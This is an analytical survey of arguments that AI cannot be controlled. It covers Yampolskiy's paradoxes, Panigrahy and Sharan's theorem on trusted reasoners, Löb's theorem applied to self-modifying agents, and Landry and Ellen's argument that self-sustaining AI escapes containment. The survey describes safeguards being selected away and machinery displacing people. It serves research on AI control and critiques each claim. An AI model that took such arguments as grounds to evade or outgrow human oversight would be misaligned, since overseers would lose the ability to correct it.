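An order normally sets a goal by dividing possible histories into those that comply and those that do not. "Disobey this very order" sets no goal, because a history would comply with it exactly when it did not comply. Yampolskiy distinguishes it from "draw a four-sided triangle", which does set a goal, though an impossible one. The difference hardly matters for control, because every controller fails in both cases, whatever system it controls. This failure is not specific to AI, since even a controller that could keep the water in a tank at a safe level forever would fail too.

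The paradox of the order "Disobey!" does prove that no machine can comply with every sentence that has the form of an order. An engineer can accept this and build a car that stops whenever a passenger says "stop" and shows an error message when a passenger says "Disobey!" The paradox does not bear on safety, since the error message harms nobody. In Yampolskiy's example of a car that stops in the middle of a highway, the danger comes from obeying a clear order.

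The comparison with Gödel is also loose. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability in one system, not to its own falsehood, and another system can prove it. Its counterpart in control would be a goal that one controller cannot achieve but another can. The example of the computer whose display opens the inlet valve is closer, because the computer cannot predict the inflow but an onlooker can. The contradiction in that example comes from the wiring, whereas in "Disobey!" it exists only in the wording of the order.

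### Delegated control and the cases in between

Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should do what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Yampolskiy argues that present people would not accept the values of these improved people, so the AI would have to impose those values or replace present people with others who hold them. An adviser with exactly our values would avoid this conflict but would be of little use.

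Yampolskiy describes delegated control as the AI being in charge, so the loss of control follows from the definition, but the loss of safety does not. In his dilemma, he treats values and knowledge as the same thing, but a doctor who fully shares a patient's wish to recover is still useful because the doctor knows more medicine. Whether different values are dangerous depends on what they are. Yampolskiy thinks it likely that the improved humanity would adopt something like antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and would die out. He supports this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which a benevolent superintelligence concludes that non-existence is best for all future conscious beings. The thought experiment describes a possible outcome but gives no reason to think it likely.

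Yampolskiy deals with implicit and aligned control in a few sentences. He says they lie between the two extremes and trade safety for control without guaranteeing either. He also draws curves in which control falls as capability rises, but does not derive them. Failure at both extremes does not imply failure in between. For example, the tank can overflow if its controller never drains anything and can run dry if it always drains 2 units, but draining one unit less than the current level keeps the water within safe limits forever.

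A reader on the online forum LessWrong made a similar objection in a comment on a summary of the paper by von Wendt and Ellen. The reader wrote that the argument is mostly about unusual meanings of words, treats two extreme cases poorly, and gives no support for the claim that nothing between them can work. The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

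The survey rests on the valid principle that nobody can control AI if doing so requires solving a problem known to be unsolvable. But for each result, someone has to prove that controlling AI does require solving such a problem. Yampolskiy's list includes Kalman's uncontrollable and unobservable systems, Ashby's law, and Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators. The first three apply only to systems that meet certain conditions, and he does not show that an AI meets them. Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than its title suggests. Von Wendt and Ellen add Rice's theorem, from which they infer that nobody can automatically test candidate AIs for safety. This holds for a test that must be right about every program, but Yampolskiy's noughts-and-crosses program shows that some individual programs can be tested.

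Yampolskiy answers opponents by saying that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that the control problem is solvable. The lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove that it is impossible, though it is reasonable to ask for evidence from someone who says that a particular AI is safe. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of proved impossible from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". He says that he is aiming at the first, but only the argument about "Disobey!" meets that standard.

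*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a different argument that he later made in a podcast interview. He compared permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine, and said that guaranteeing it would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. This argument rests on experience with software. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of physics, but no theorem implies that complex software must contain a harmful bug. The experience is still relevant because small risks add up, as they do for a monitor that misses 1% of an agent's actions. But this reasoning assumes that the risk stays constant. If the yearly risk of disaster started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2% forever.

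### A program that one system cannot judge

A much closer counterpart to Gödel's theorem comes from Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which appeared at FORC, a conference on responsible computing, in 2026. They consider an AI system that receives a problem and either answers it or abstains by saying "don't know". Their theorem uses three definitions:

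- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. Abstaining does not count as false.
- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

According to the theorem, no system that is both accurate and trusted can be a human-level reasoner. The main example is deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question.

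1. Write a program G that runs A on the text of G.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", G goes into an endless loop. If A answers anything else, G stops.
3. Suppose that A answers "well-behaved". Then G loops, so the answer is false and A is not accurate.
4. An accurate A must therefore answer something else. Then G stops, so G is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, which leaves only "don't know".

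G is almost the same as the program q in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. But q defeats a test that must always answer, whereas A may abstain, so the result is a problem that A cannot solve rather than a contradiction.

Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems that toss coins or sometimes run forever. In this version, the new program receives a program P and a record of A's computation about P, instead of running A itself. It checks the record step by step, which always ends. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, the new program runs P on the same pair of inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, any P that gets this verdict stops, so the new program always stops too. But if A ever judged the new program well-behaved, someone could give the new program its own text and the record of that verdict.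 Its output would then have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

### Why trust lets people prove what the system cannot say

Step 4 assumes that A is accurate. People who trust A can therefore conclude that G is well-behaved, which gives them a proof of a few lines for a problem that A can never solve. Anyone else can conclude only that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. If A is inaccurate, G may loop, in which case the proof's conclusion is false.

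Similarly, in logic, a formal system F cannot prove its Gödel sentence, but one can prove it by adding the axiom that F is consistent. The humans in the theorem do better than A because they are allowed to use an extra assumption, not because they reason better.

A may even be able to work out the same proof, but it cannot report the result where G will read it. Suppose a second program also runs A on the text of G and responds in the same way, but its own text differs from G's by one extra space. This program always does exactly what G does, yet A can correctly call it well-behaved, because its behavior does not depend on A's answer about the second program. The computer that prints its prediction of the inflow in a locked box is a similar case.

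The problem remains even with a time limit. Suppose a program runs A on the question of whether the program itself halts within T steps. If A answers "no", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If A answers "no" early enough for the program to stop within T steps, A is wrong. An accurate A with fewer than about T steps must therefore answer "don't know", although anyone who trusts A can give a short proof that the program will not halt in time. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a search for a path through a finite graph, so their result, unlike the containment theorem, does not need unlimited memory. But if A takes more than T steps, it can correctly answer "no", because the deadline has already passed.

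They extend the theorem to every property that Rice's theorem covers, including whether a program does harm. The program runs A on itself and does harm only if A classifies it as harmless. If A is accurate and does no harm itself, the program is harmless, but A cannot classify it as harmless. As with the containment theorem, an overseer who runs only the programs that A classifies as harmless rejects this harmless program, but nobody is hurt.

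### When the system may be wrong sometimes

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that are only approximately right. Both the system and the programs it judges may toss coins, so a program can have a probability of halting. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it has a probability p above zero of saying "halts" about a program, that program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for "does not halt".

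The new program repeatedly runs the system on the program's own text until it can determine, with 99% reliability, whether p is above or below one half. If p seems to be above one half, the program loops; otherwise it stops.

| Chance p that the system says "halts" | How often the program halts | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 10%, because the repeated test seldom ends | At least 25% |
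| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 99% | Less than 75% |

The only possibility left is that the system never says "halts". The program then halts at least 99% of the time, so the system can never give the answer that is almost certainly right. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain, but their definition also allows it to say "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, which is within the permitted 0.25.

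Panigrahy and Sharan require the system to be close to right about each program separately, which is stronger than the usual meaning of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and such a forecaster can still be badly wrong about one unusual day. Panigrahy and Sharan's proof does not apply to a system that is calibrated only on average.

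### From "safe AGI" to "accurate reasoning"

In the first version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan called an accurate system "safe" and a human-level reasoner "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so the theorem read as a proof that safe, trusted AGI is impossible. The published terms describe the result better. A system that never made a false statement would be "safe" in the old sense but could still do great harm, and a system that is often wrong about whether programs stop may be quite harmless.

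The paper notes that the theorem concerns the worst case, and that the system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem also does not rule out a system that meets looser definitions of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning. Training a new system to solve G does not help in general, because someone can write a new G for the new system. The paper adds, more tentatively, that programs that query an AI system about themselves may not be far-fetched once such systems have general-purpose abilities.

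The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human reasoning is superior to AI, a claim that the Gödel-style arguments against AI control do not make. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's 1961 claim that every consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic has formulas it cannot prove but "which we can see to be true". Lucas inferred that a human mind is not a machine. Penrose supposes that he is a formal system F. He adds this supposition to F and sees that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true, though that system cannot prove it. He concludes that he cannot be F.

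Panigrahy and Sharan mention a central objection, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. The Gödel sentence is true only if the system F is consistent, so someone who does not know whether F is consistent cannot "see" that the sentence is true. They avoid the objection by making accuracy an explicit assumption. Their argument can also be reversed to limit what a person can answer. Suppose a program asks a mathematician whether it will stop, waits an hour, and loops only if she types "yes". She cannot truthfully type "yes", because the program would then loop. An AI that trusts her to type only truths can therefore prove that the program will stop.

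Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no set of guardrails for blocking harmful requests to chatbots can be completely robust.

### Löb's theorem

People trust Panigrahy and Sharan's system, so it does not have to trust itself. An AI that rewrites its own program, however, has to decide whether to trust the next version's reasoning. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far proofs can justify that trust.

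Let T be a formal theory with enough arithmetic, and let □φ be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that φ is true if T proves it, so it expresses trust in T's proofs. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out, T can prove this sentence only when it already proves φ. T therefore cannot prove it for any φ that it cannot settle.

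A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Add not-φ to T as an axiom, and call the result T′.
2. T′ proves not-φ, and it also proves □φ → φ. So it proves not-□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
3. T′ would be inconsistent exactly if T proved φ. T′ can prove this fact about itself, so from step 2 it proves that T′ is consistent.
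4. By the second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T′ is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The difficulty they found is known as the Löbian obstacle.

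Suppose the tank's controller acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and suppose that it is considering a successor which follows the same rule with the same T. To approve the successor, the controller must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action b only after proving in T that b is safe. So what it needs is, for every b,

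□(b is safe) → b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The controller therefore cannot approve the successor simply because the successor will check its own actions.

The obstacle is most striking for an action that T proves is unsafe, such as draining nothing at level 3. To prove that the successor will never take this action because of a proof that it is safe, the controller would have to prove that T contains no such proof. Since T already proves the action unsafe, this would amount to proving that T is consistent, which T cannot do. So the controller cannot rule out, by this kind of reasoning, that its successor will find a "proof" that draining nothing is safe.

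This obstacle hardly matters for a tank, because the controller can read the successor's program and check what it does at each of three safe levels without considering its reasons. The obstacle becomes serious when nobody can list beforehand the situations the successor will face, or when the successor is too capable for its choices to be predictable. MIRI calls reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection. Its *New report* (2015) presents a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

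The obstacle makes the agent too cautious rather than unsafe. The successor may be safe, and a person who believes that T is sound can see this, but the agent cannot prove it because it may use only T.

### Ways round the obstacle

One way for an agent to trust its successor is to give it a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, but the fifth successor has only T₀ and cannot approve a successor in the same way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the obstacle itself as a sequence of agents whose theories must become weaker and weaker.

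Another way is to restrict what a successor may change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent only think while the first one acts. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it may not change some parts of its code. The proof-carrying code from the debate about self-rewriting systems works this way. Its checker stays fixed, and the engineers outside the system, rather than the system itself, trust the checker's theory. The obstacle returns only if the system tries to replace the checker as well.

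Other researchers have changed the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also offers a solution in which the agent reasons about what it may assert, a looser notion than what it can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Limiting the agent's time and memory is not enough, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length.

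A more radical response is to stop requiring proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected in 2014 that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not from logic. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but *Understanding Trust* sketches results of that sort for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* also finds it plausible that a system that makes revisable estimates from incomplete arguments could trust itself.

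A Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the total risk of error across all future changes. The system might allow a 1% risk on the first change and 0.5% on the second, halving the risk each time, so that the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below 2%. The guarantee holds only if the tests are valid, and it covers only the objective they measure.

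*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of such tests by considering a gate, a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects each proposed update to an AI. Suppose the current version scores 0, and a candidate is an improvement if it outputs 1. Someone can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is. The paper acknowledges that this is close to Rice's theorem. It also proves that a gate that tosses coins cannot have at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each candidate. If it could, a program could simulate all the coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would give an always-correct gate without randomness, and the first argument rules that out.

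Their gate has to accept every improvement and reject everything else. A gate that rejects all updates never wrongly accepts one, and a gate that demands a proof can also accept some improvements. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can meet both requirements if it considers only a fixed number of proposals and judges them by a score it can compute within a fixed time. But this score may differ from what people want. They construct a series of updates that each raise this score and lower the true one. For example, each new version might learn the answer to one more question on a fixed test and forget two answers that the test does not cover.

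In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described what it would take to prove that an AI cannot keep its goals stable. One possibility is to prove that the AI cannot modify itself many times while its goals remain knowably stable and the total risk of failure remains low. The Löbian obstacle falls short of this because it rules out only one method of approving successors. Wu and colleagues' risk budget keeps the total risk low for a measurable objective. Löb's theorem does not address whether the real goal is measurable.

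### Which kind of limit each argument reaches

The order "Disobey!" gives a non-existence result because no controller can carry it out. But the order is a contradiction, and the result holds for every plant. Yampolskiy's arguments about the other three types of control do not prove non-existence, undecidability or unprovability.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows a kind of unprovability in which one system cannot give the correct answer about one program, though people can prove that answer by assuming more than the system can use. The Löbian obstacle is unprovability in the strict sense, relative to the theory T. Gumbau Mezquita similarly concludes from Gödel's theorem that any theory rich enough to describe a fully general AI is incomplete. This leaves open whether such a theory can prove or disprove that a particular AI is safe.

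Unprovability implies that AI is uncontrollable only under the further assumption that a controller cannot succeed unless its success can be proved in a given theory. The tank whose inlet depends on a search for integer solutions is a counterexample to this assumption, because its controller succeeds even though ZFC cannot prove that it does.

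## Landry and Ellen's argument that self-sustaining AI cannot be contained

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that no controller can keep AI safe for people once the AI can sustain itself without them. Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote a summary of Yampolskiy's paper, has worked with Landry to explain the argument to AI safety researchers. If the argument succeeds, it shows that no such controller can exist, which is a stronger result than undecidability or unprovability. It combines natural selection with limits on what a controller can observe and correct, and does not use self-reference.

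Landry and Ellen call the theory substrate-needs convergence. According to the theory, self-sustaining AI will gradually come to serve the needs of its substrate, the physical material it runs on. *Substrate Needs Convergence* makes the strongest version of the claim, that it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life.

### The argument in seven steps

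Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), written with Ellen's help, sets out the argument in nine steps without taking a side. That version and Ellen's own account can be condensed into seven steps.

1. An AI that needs no people must repair, replace and retrain its own parts, so its parts keep changing.
2. To keep the effects of these changes safe, a control system has to detect them, model them, simulate where they lead, evaluate the result and correct it.
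3. Each of these tasks has a limit, so some effects escape correction.
4. Some of the effects that escape help the parts that cause them to last, grow or multiply. Those parts become more common, whatever goals the AI started with.
5. Stopping this selection would take more control than any system can have.
6. Artificial parts thrive in conditions that people cannot survive.
7. So the machinery eventually changes the Earth until people die out.

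Step 4 does not require the AI to want anything. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of small dinosaurs, whose hair-like growths became feathers and then wings although no dinosaur planned to fly. The change that spreads might be a piece of learned code, a slightly different robot or a new connection between old parts. Ellen adds that selection also acts on the safeguards. If a control system holds the machinery back, parts that have lost it will spread faster than parts that still have it.

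Ellen and a reader who commented on Petillo's summary both identified step 5 as the crux. Petillo says proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his summary, which is meant only to show that the argument is plausible.

### Limits at every stage of control

Ellen lists limits for each of the five tasks in step 2.

| Task | Limit |
|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors pick up only part of what happens, and a difference too small to measure can grow large in a chaotic system |
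| Model | The world is more complicated than any model that fits inside the machinery, and the AI cannot model code that it will learn from future inputs |
| Simulate | Some computations have no shortcut, so nobody can find out the result faster than by running them |
| Evaluate | The AI must weigh many kinds of effect against one another, and somebody must choose the standards |
| Correct | Correction takes time, and devices in one place may be unable to undo effects that have spread |

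Ellen poses most of these limits as questions for researchers, and no one has calculated them. The earlier theorems on delay and information prove impossibility only because they compare a calculated limit with the rate at which errors grow. For the limit on modelling, Ellen cites Conant and Ashby's theorem, which is too weak to provide such a limit.

For the evaluation step, Ellen cites the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. But fast algorithms can always find a set whose value is within 1% of the best, and keeping the air breathable does not require the best choice.

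To give an intuition about which limits matter, Petillo contrasts a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. The atoms in the gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. With the three bodies, small errors in a prediction grow exponentially. Step 5 requires that errors also grow this way when predicting how the AI will affect the conditions people need. That is probably true of some effects and not others. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

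### Why machines would need a different Earth

Landry gives his reasons for step 6 in a dialogue called *No People as Pets*, which Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises. Silicon compounds generally react at 500 to 3,000 degrees Celsius and carbon compounds at −100 to 500. Life needs oxygen and water, but oxygen makes machines rust. People would therefore need a barrier between their own ecosystem and the machines', and only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it. It would have to hold perfectly for ever, because a single hole could let through machinery that multiplies without limit. According to Yen, the machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier, because people could offer them no useful labour, intelligence or means of reproduction.

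Different temperatures do not by themselves make the two incompatible. A furnace can melt silicon at 1,400 degrees while its operators stand in a cool room, and thousands of people work in chip factories. Step 6 therefore holds only if the machinery spreads until its heat, its poisons or its use of land reaches everyone. One reader suggested that the machines could use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen replied that a population of parts does not decide to leave, and that any that stayed would keep multiplying. Likewise, the single hole is fatal only if nobody removes what comes through while there is still little of it.

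Linda Linsefors objected that Yen's argument restates the familiar alignment problem. An AI that nobody designed to care about people will not protect them for its own benefit, but this does not show that nobody can design an AI to care. A reply to her claimed that two agents' goals can stay aligned only to the extent that the agents share a metabolism. The reply did not derive this principle, and caring for something does not generally require sharing its needs, since people preserve cathedrals even though cathedrals have no metabolism.

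Yen also considers whether an AI could track a few quantities, such as temperature, and keep them within the range that people need. Yen answers mainly that the AI would have no reason to do so, but step 5 is a claim about what any controller could achieve, whatever its motives.

### How much the definitions carry

Ellen, in *Limits to Control*, defines all the main terms:

- **Control:** one system's ability to influence another so as to reach the states it wants. For fully autonomous AI, this requires tracking effects inside the system and then correcting them outside it.
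- **AI safety:** the surrounding conditions that the AI's operations cause stay within the range that people need to survive.
- **Long term:** for ever in theory, and hundreds of years in practice.
- **Fully autonomous AI:** any assembly of artificial components that persistently learns new functions from its environment, and so maintains and adapts its components, without needing people or other organic life.

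Safety in this sense is a goal of staying within a set, like the tank's goal. It is a very weak requirement, since an AI that imprisoned everyone but kept them healthy would meet it. This makes the conclusion stronger, because the claim is that no controller can ensure even this much safety.

The other definitions make the conclusion easier to reach. The definition of fully autonomous AI already contains step 1, and it excludes today's AI, which depends on people to build its chips and power stations, and any AI that eventually stops learning. One reader suggested that an AI that cared about people and foresaw the danger would shut itself down. A defender of the argument replied that such an AI might conclude that alignment is impossible and keep some other goal instead. The suggestion still shows that the argument, even if sound, applies only to AI that keeps running, so building an AI that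 could sustain itself need not end in disaster.

Yen's definition goes further by giving the AI "self-agency", meaning that nothing limits its decisions. No controller can therefore limit them, so the conclusion that the AI cannot be contained follows from the definition. Linsefors pointed out that there is no strong reason to build such an AI. Yen relies on the same definition when using Rice's theorem against error-correcting systems. Yen grants that a program can check certain programs for safety, but says that nobody can restrict an AI with self-agency to writing only those. But the fixed checker in proof-carrying code imposes this restriction.

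The second half of Ellen's definition of control leaves out safety that comes from the plant's design, as with the tank's overflow pipe. A proof that covered every method would also have to rule out such designs for AI.

The two meanings of "long term" lead to very different requirements. Over an endless future, any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to certainty. Over 500 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 39%, and a yearly risk of 0.002% to only 1%. A proof about the endless future therefore implies nothing about the next few centuries. Landry estimates that selection among the components would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years, but Ellen gives no calculation for this figure.

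### The intended proof by contradiction

Ellen separates two conclusions. "Uncontainability" means that nobody can soundly guarantee that the risk of human extinction will stay below some acceptable level. "Convergence" means that the probability of extinction approaches 1 over time. Uncontainability does not imply convergence, just as a tank need not overflow because ZFC cannot prove it safe.

The planned proof of the stronger conclusion starts from the assumption that a fully autonomous AI stays safe in the long term. In the argument, selection pushes the AI's effects out of the safe range unless something corrects them, and the limits on control prevent sufficient correction. The effects therefore leave the safe range, which contradicts the assumption.

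This reasoning is valid, but all the difficulty is in the second sentence of the proof. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an earlier description of the same research programme, Ellen described dynamics that are "impossible to control". The later wording, "cannot be sufficiently controlled", is more precise because it raises the question of how much control is enough.

Ellen compares the form of the argument with Gödel's theorem and with Galois theory, which shows that no general formula using roots solves fifth-degree equations. He calls the comparison a teaching device and does not use either as a premise. The data-rate theorem is more similar to the argument because it also compares the growth of something harmful with a controller's ability to counter it, but unlike the argument, it quantifies both.

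Landry and Ellen argue that selection can act on every physical effect of the machinery, whereas a control system can track only a small fraction of those effects. Ellen adds that this gap widens as the AI grows, because the number of possible interactions between components grows faster than the number of components. A million components, for example, form about 500 billion pairs. But the size of the gap does not determine whether the AI can be controlled, for the same reason that an overseer does not need as many responses as a machine has behaviours. Every component needs energy, so a limit on the total energy supply restrains all growth, however many kinds of component there are. Ellen's point about safeguards still applies, since something has to enforce the limit.

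### The hashiness model

Landry explained his reasoning to Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, in about eight hours of conversation. This led to a simplified model that mathematicians might be able to analyse. The model is named after hash functions, which scramble a text into a short string of bits so thoroughly that changing one letter of the text changes about half the bits.

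Sandberg proposed representing the AI by functions of binary inputs. These functions differ in how many logical operations they need and in how much they mix information, which he called their "hashiness". A control system has to keep the function's output within a desired set. Ellen would ask how many of the AI's possible outputs are lethal, how finely these are mixed with the harmless ones, and whether a control system simpler than the AI can tell them apart.

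Two extreme cases show how the answer could depend on hashiness. If the AI copies its input, a controller can get any output by choosing the input. If the AI scrambles its input perfectly, the controller can only try one input after another until it finds a safe output. This takes two attempts on average if half the outputs are safe, but about 10²⁴ if a safe output must have 80 particular bits right.

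Hashiness alone does not prevent control. If only one output in a hundred is safe but the controller can simulate 10,000 inputs before it acts, the probability that none of them gives a safe output is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The controller is likely to fail only if safe outputs are extremely rare or if it cannot run the simulation, for instance because the consequences depend on a world it cannot copy.

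Too much hashiness would also undermine the argument. An AI cannot learn to predict a world that scrambles everything, yet the argument assumes machinery that keeps its own mines, factories and power stations running for centuries. The world would have to be predictable enough for the AI to maintain these but too unpredictable for it to keep the air breathable. Ellen's account of selection suggests an answer, since parts that happen to survive will persist even if nobody predicted anything. But the proof would then have to model selection as well as scrambling.

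### Logical or practical impossibility

In an exchange with Ellen on LessWrong, one reader accepted that the needs of the substrate exert a real pressure but denied that it must overcome every other pressure. At best, the reader wrote, the argument shows that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that a solution is logically impossible. It is easy to describe toy worlds in which the conclusion is false. For example, on a planet whose only source of energy is too weak to alter the climate or poison the air, machinery could go on learning and repairing itself forever while conditions stayed safe. The contradiction must therefore depend on facts about our world, not on the definitions alone.

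Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify restricting AI development. He added that anyone who disputes the argument must first show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model. But a critic who says that step 5 lacks a proof does not have to prove the opposite.

### Whether correction can keep up with selection

The same reader gave examples of restraint that lasts. Parents toilet-train their children, and most Hindus in India have refrained from eating cattle for many centuries. The reader suggested that an AI might similarly have an instinct against pollution, and that a society of AIs might have a culture that protects people. Ellen answered that children depend on their parents and can do only local damage, and that people and cattle need nearly the same environment. He also considered 4,000 years of Hinduism too short to count on an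 evolutionary timescale. Machines may evolve much faster than mammals, so the number of generations and the accuracy of copying matter more to both arguments than calendar years do.

Machines have an advantage in accurate copying. Selection needs differences that pass from one generation to the next, but a 256-bit checksum misses a random copying error only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Ellen accepts that error correction works well for bits. He is concerned about changes that the AI makes deliberately as it learns, because a checksum can verify that a copy is exact but not that a new function is harmless.

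The reader also mentioned the engineering method of building many safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. With six independent safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all six fail in the same year is one in a trillion. Ellen replied that this works for aircraft software because conditions are stable and engineers know what they have to protect, whereas a learning machine will outgrow its original safeguards. His reply challenges the calculation's assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a change the machine learns will disable all six together, the risk is a billion times higher.

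Another critic said that chip factories make mistakes all the time, but people and machines notice and correct them before they accumulate and kill everyone in the factory. According to Ellen, the mistakes get corrected because the factories need living workers, a constraint that self-sustaining AI would remove. In the discussion of Petillo's summary, a defender of the argument cited a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. This example shows that control sometimes fails, but step 5 requires failures to build on one another, and flying has become much safer over the decades as engineers learned from accidents. The defender answered that the AI itself keeps learning, so the number of unknown factors never falls.

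A simple model shows what the disagreement is about. Let h(t) be the number of harmful components in period t. Without correction, they multiply by a factor g in each period. The control system removes a fraction c of them, and m new ones arise:

h(t+1) = g(1 − c)h(t) + m.

If g(1 − c) is below 1, the number of components levels off. If components double each period, a control system that removes 60% of them holds their number at 5m, although it never catches them all. If it removes 40%, the number grows without limit. To prevent this, the system must remove more than 1 − 1/g of the components each period, which is 50% here. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate what share of a population they need to vaccinate.

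Imperfect control can therefore be enough if c stays above the threshold and 5m harmful components is a survivable number. Selection against safeguards would make c fall. If c starts at 60% and loses 1% of its value each period, it drops below 50% after 19 periods, and growth outpaces control. If something repairs the safeguards as fast as they wear out, c does not fall.

Petillo compares harmful components to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. He leaves aside whether an AI would do better or worse than the immune system, which he describes as a question of likelihood. Biology offers some evidence against the view that control must weaken as a system grows. Large whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people but do not get cancer a thousand times as often, apparently because they have evolved better defences. Dan Hendrycks has also argued that natural selection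 will favour dangerous AI, but he thinks developers can counter it by designing AIs' motivations, restricting their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. Ellen considers Hendrycks's analysis too coarse, because selection also acts on components smaller than a whole AI agent.

### From private notation to mathematics

Some critics have objected to the form of Landry's work more than to its content. One noted that the work draws on his 517-page book on metaphysics, which uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses, and argued that anyone who announces a scientific result must present it clearly and in a standard way. Ellen responded by replacing "proof" with "formal reasoning". He added that software verification and analytic philosophy also have proofs outside ordinary mathematical notation. This is true, but a proof in software verification follows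 published rules that let anyone, or even a machine, check each step.

When a reader of Petillo's summary asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen did not provide one. He asked whether readers would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar language, and said they had to understand the shape of the argument before its formal version could help them.

According to the description of a project to formalise the hashiness model, Landry had written his reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and "precise analytical language", which other researchers could not readily follow. At that point, nobody had written a theorem in mathematical notation that proved uncontainability from sound premises about the world. The project, with Sandberg as research lead, was to draft at least one paper by April. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu as team members and describes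 the result as a first, exploratory step towards finding the parameters that matter for controlling an agent.

In June 2025, Yampolskiy, Sandberg, Landry and others were due to meet for three days at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. HorizonOmega's announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, treats whether people can keep enough control over AI as an open question. Veron's session was to present toy models of control, and Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits was titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" That question applies to Landry and Ellen's argument, because knowing that every stage of control has some limit does not show whether that limit is above or below what safety requires.

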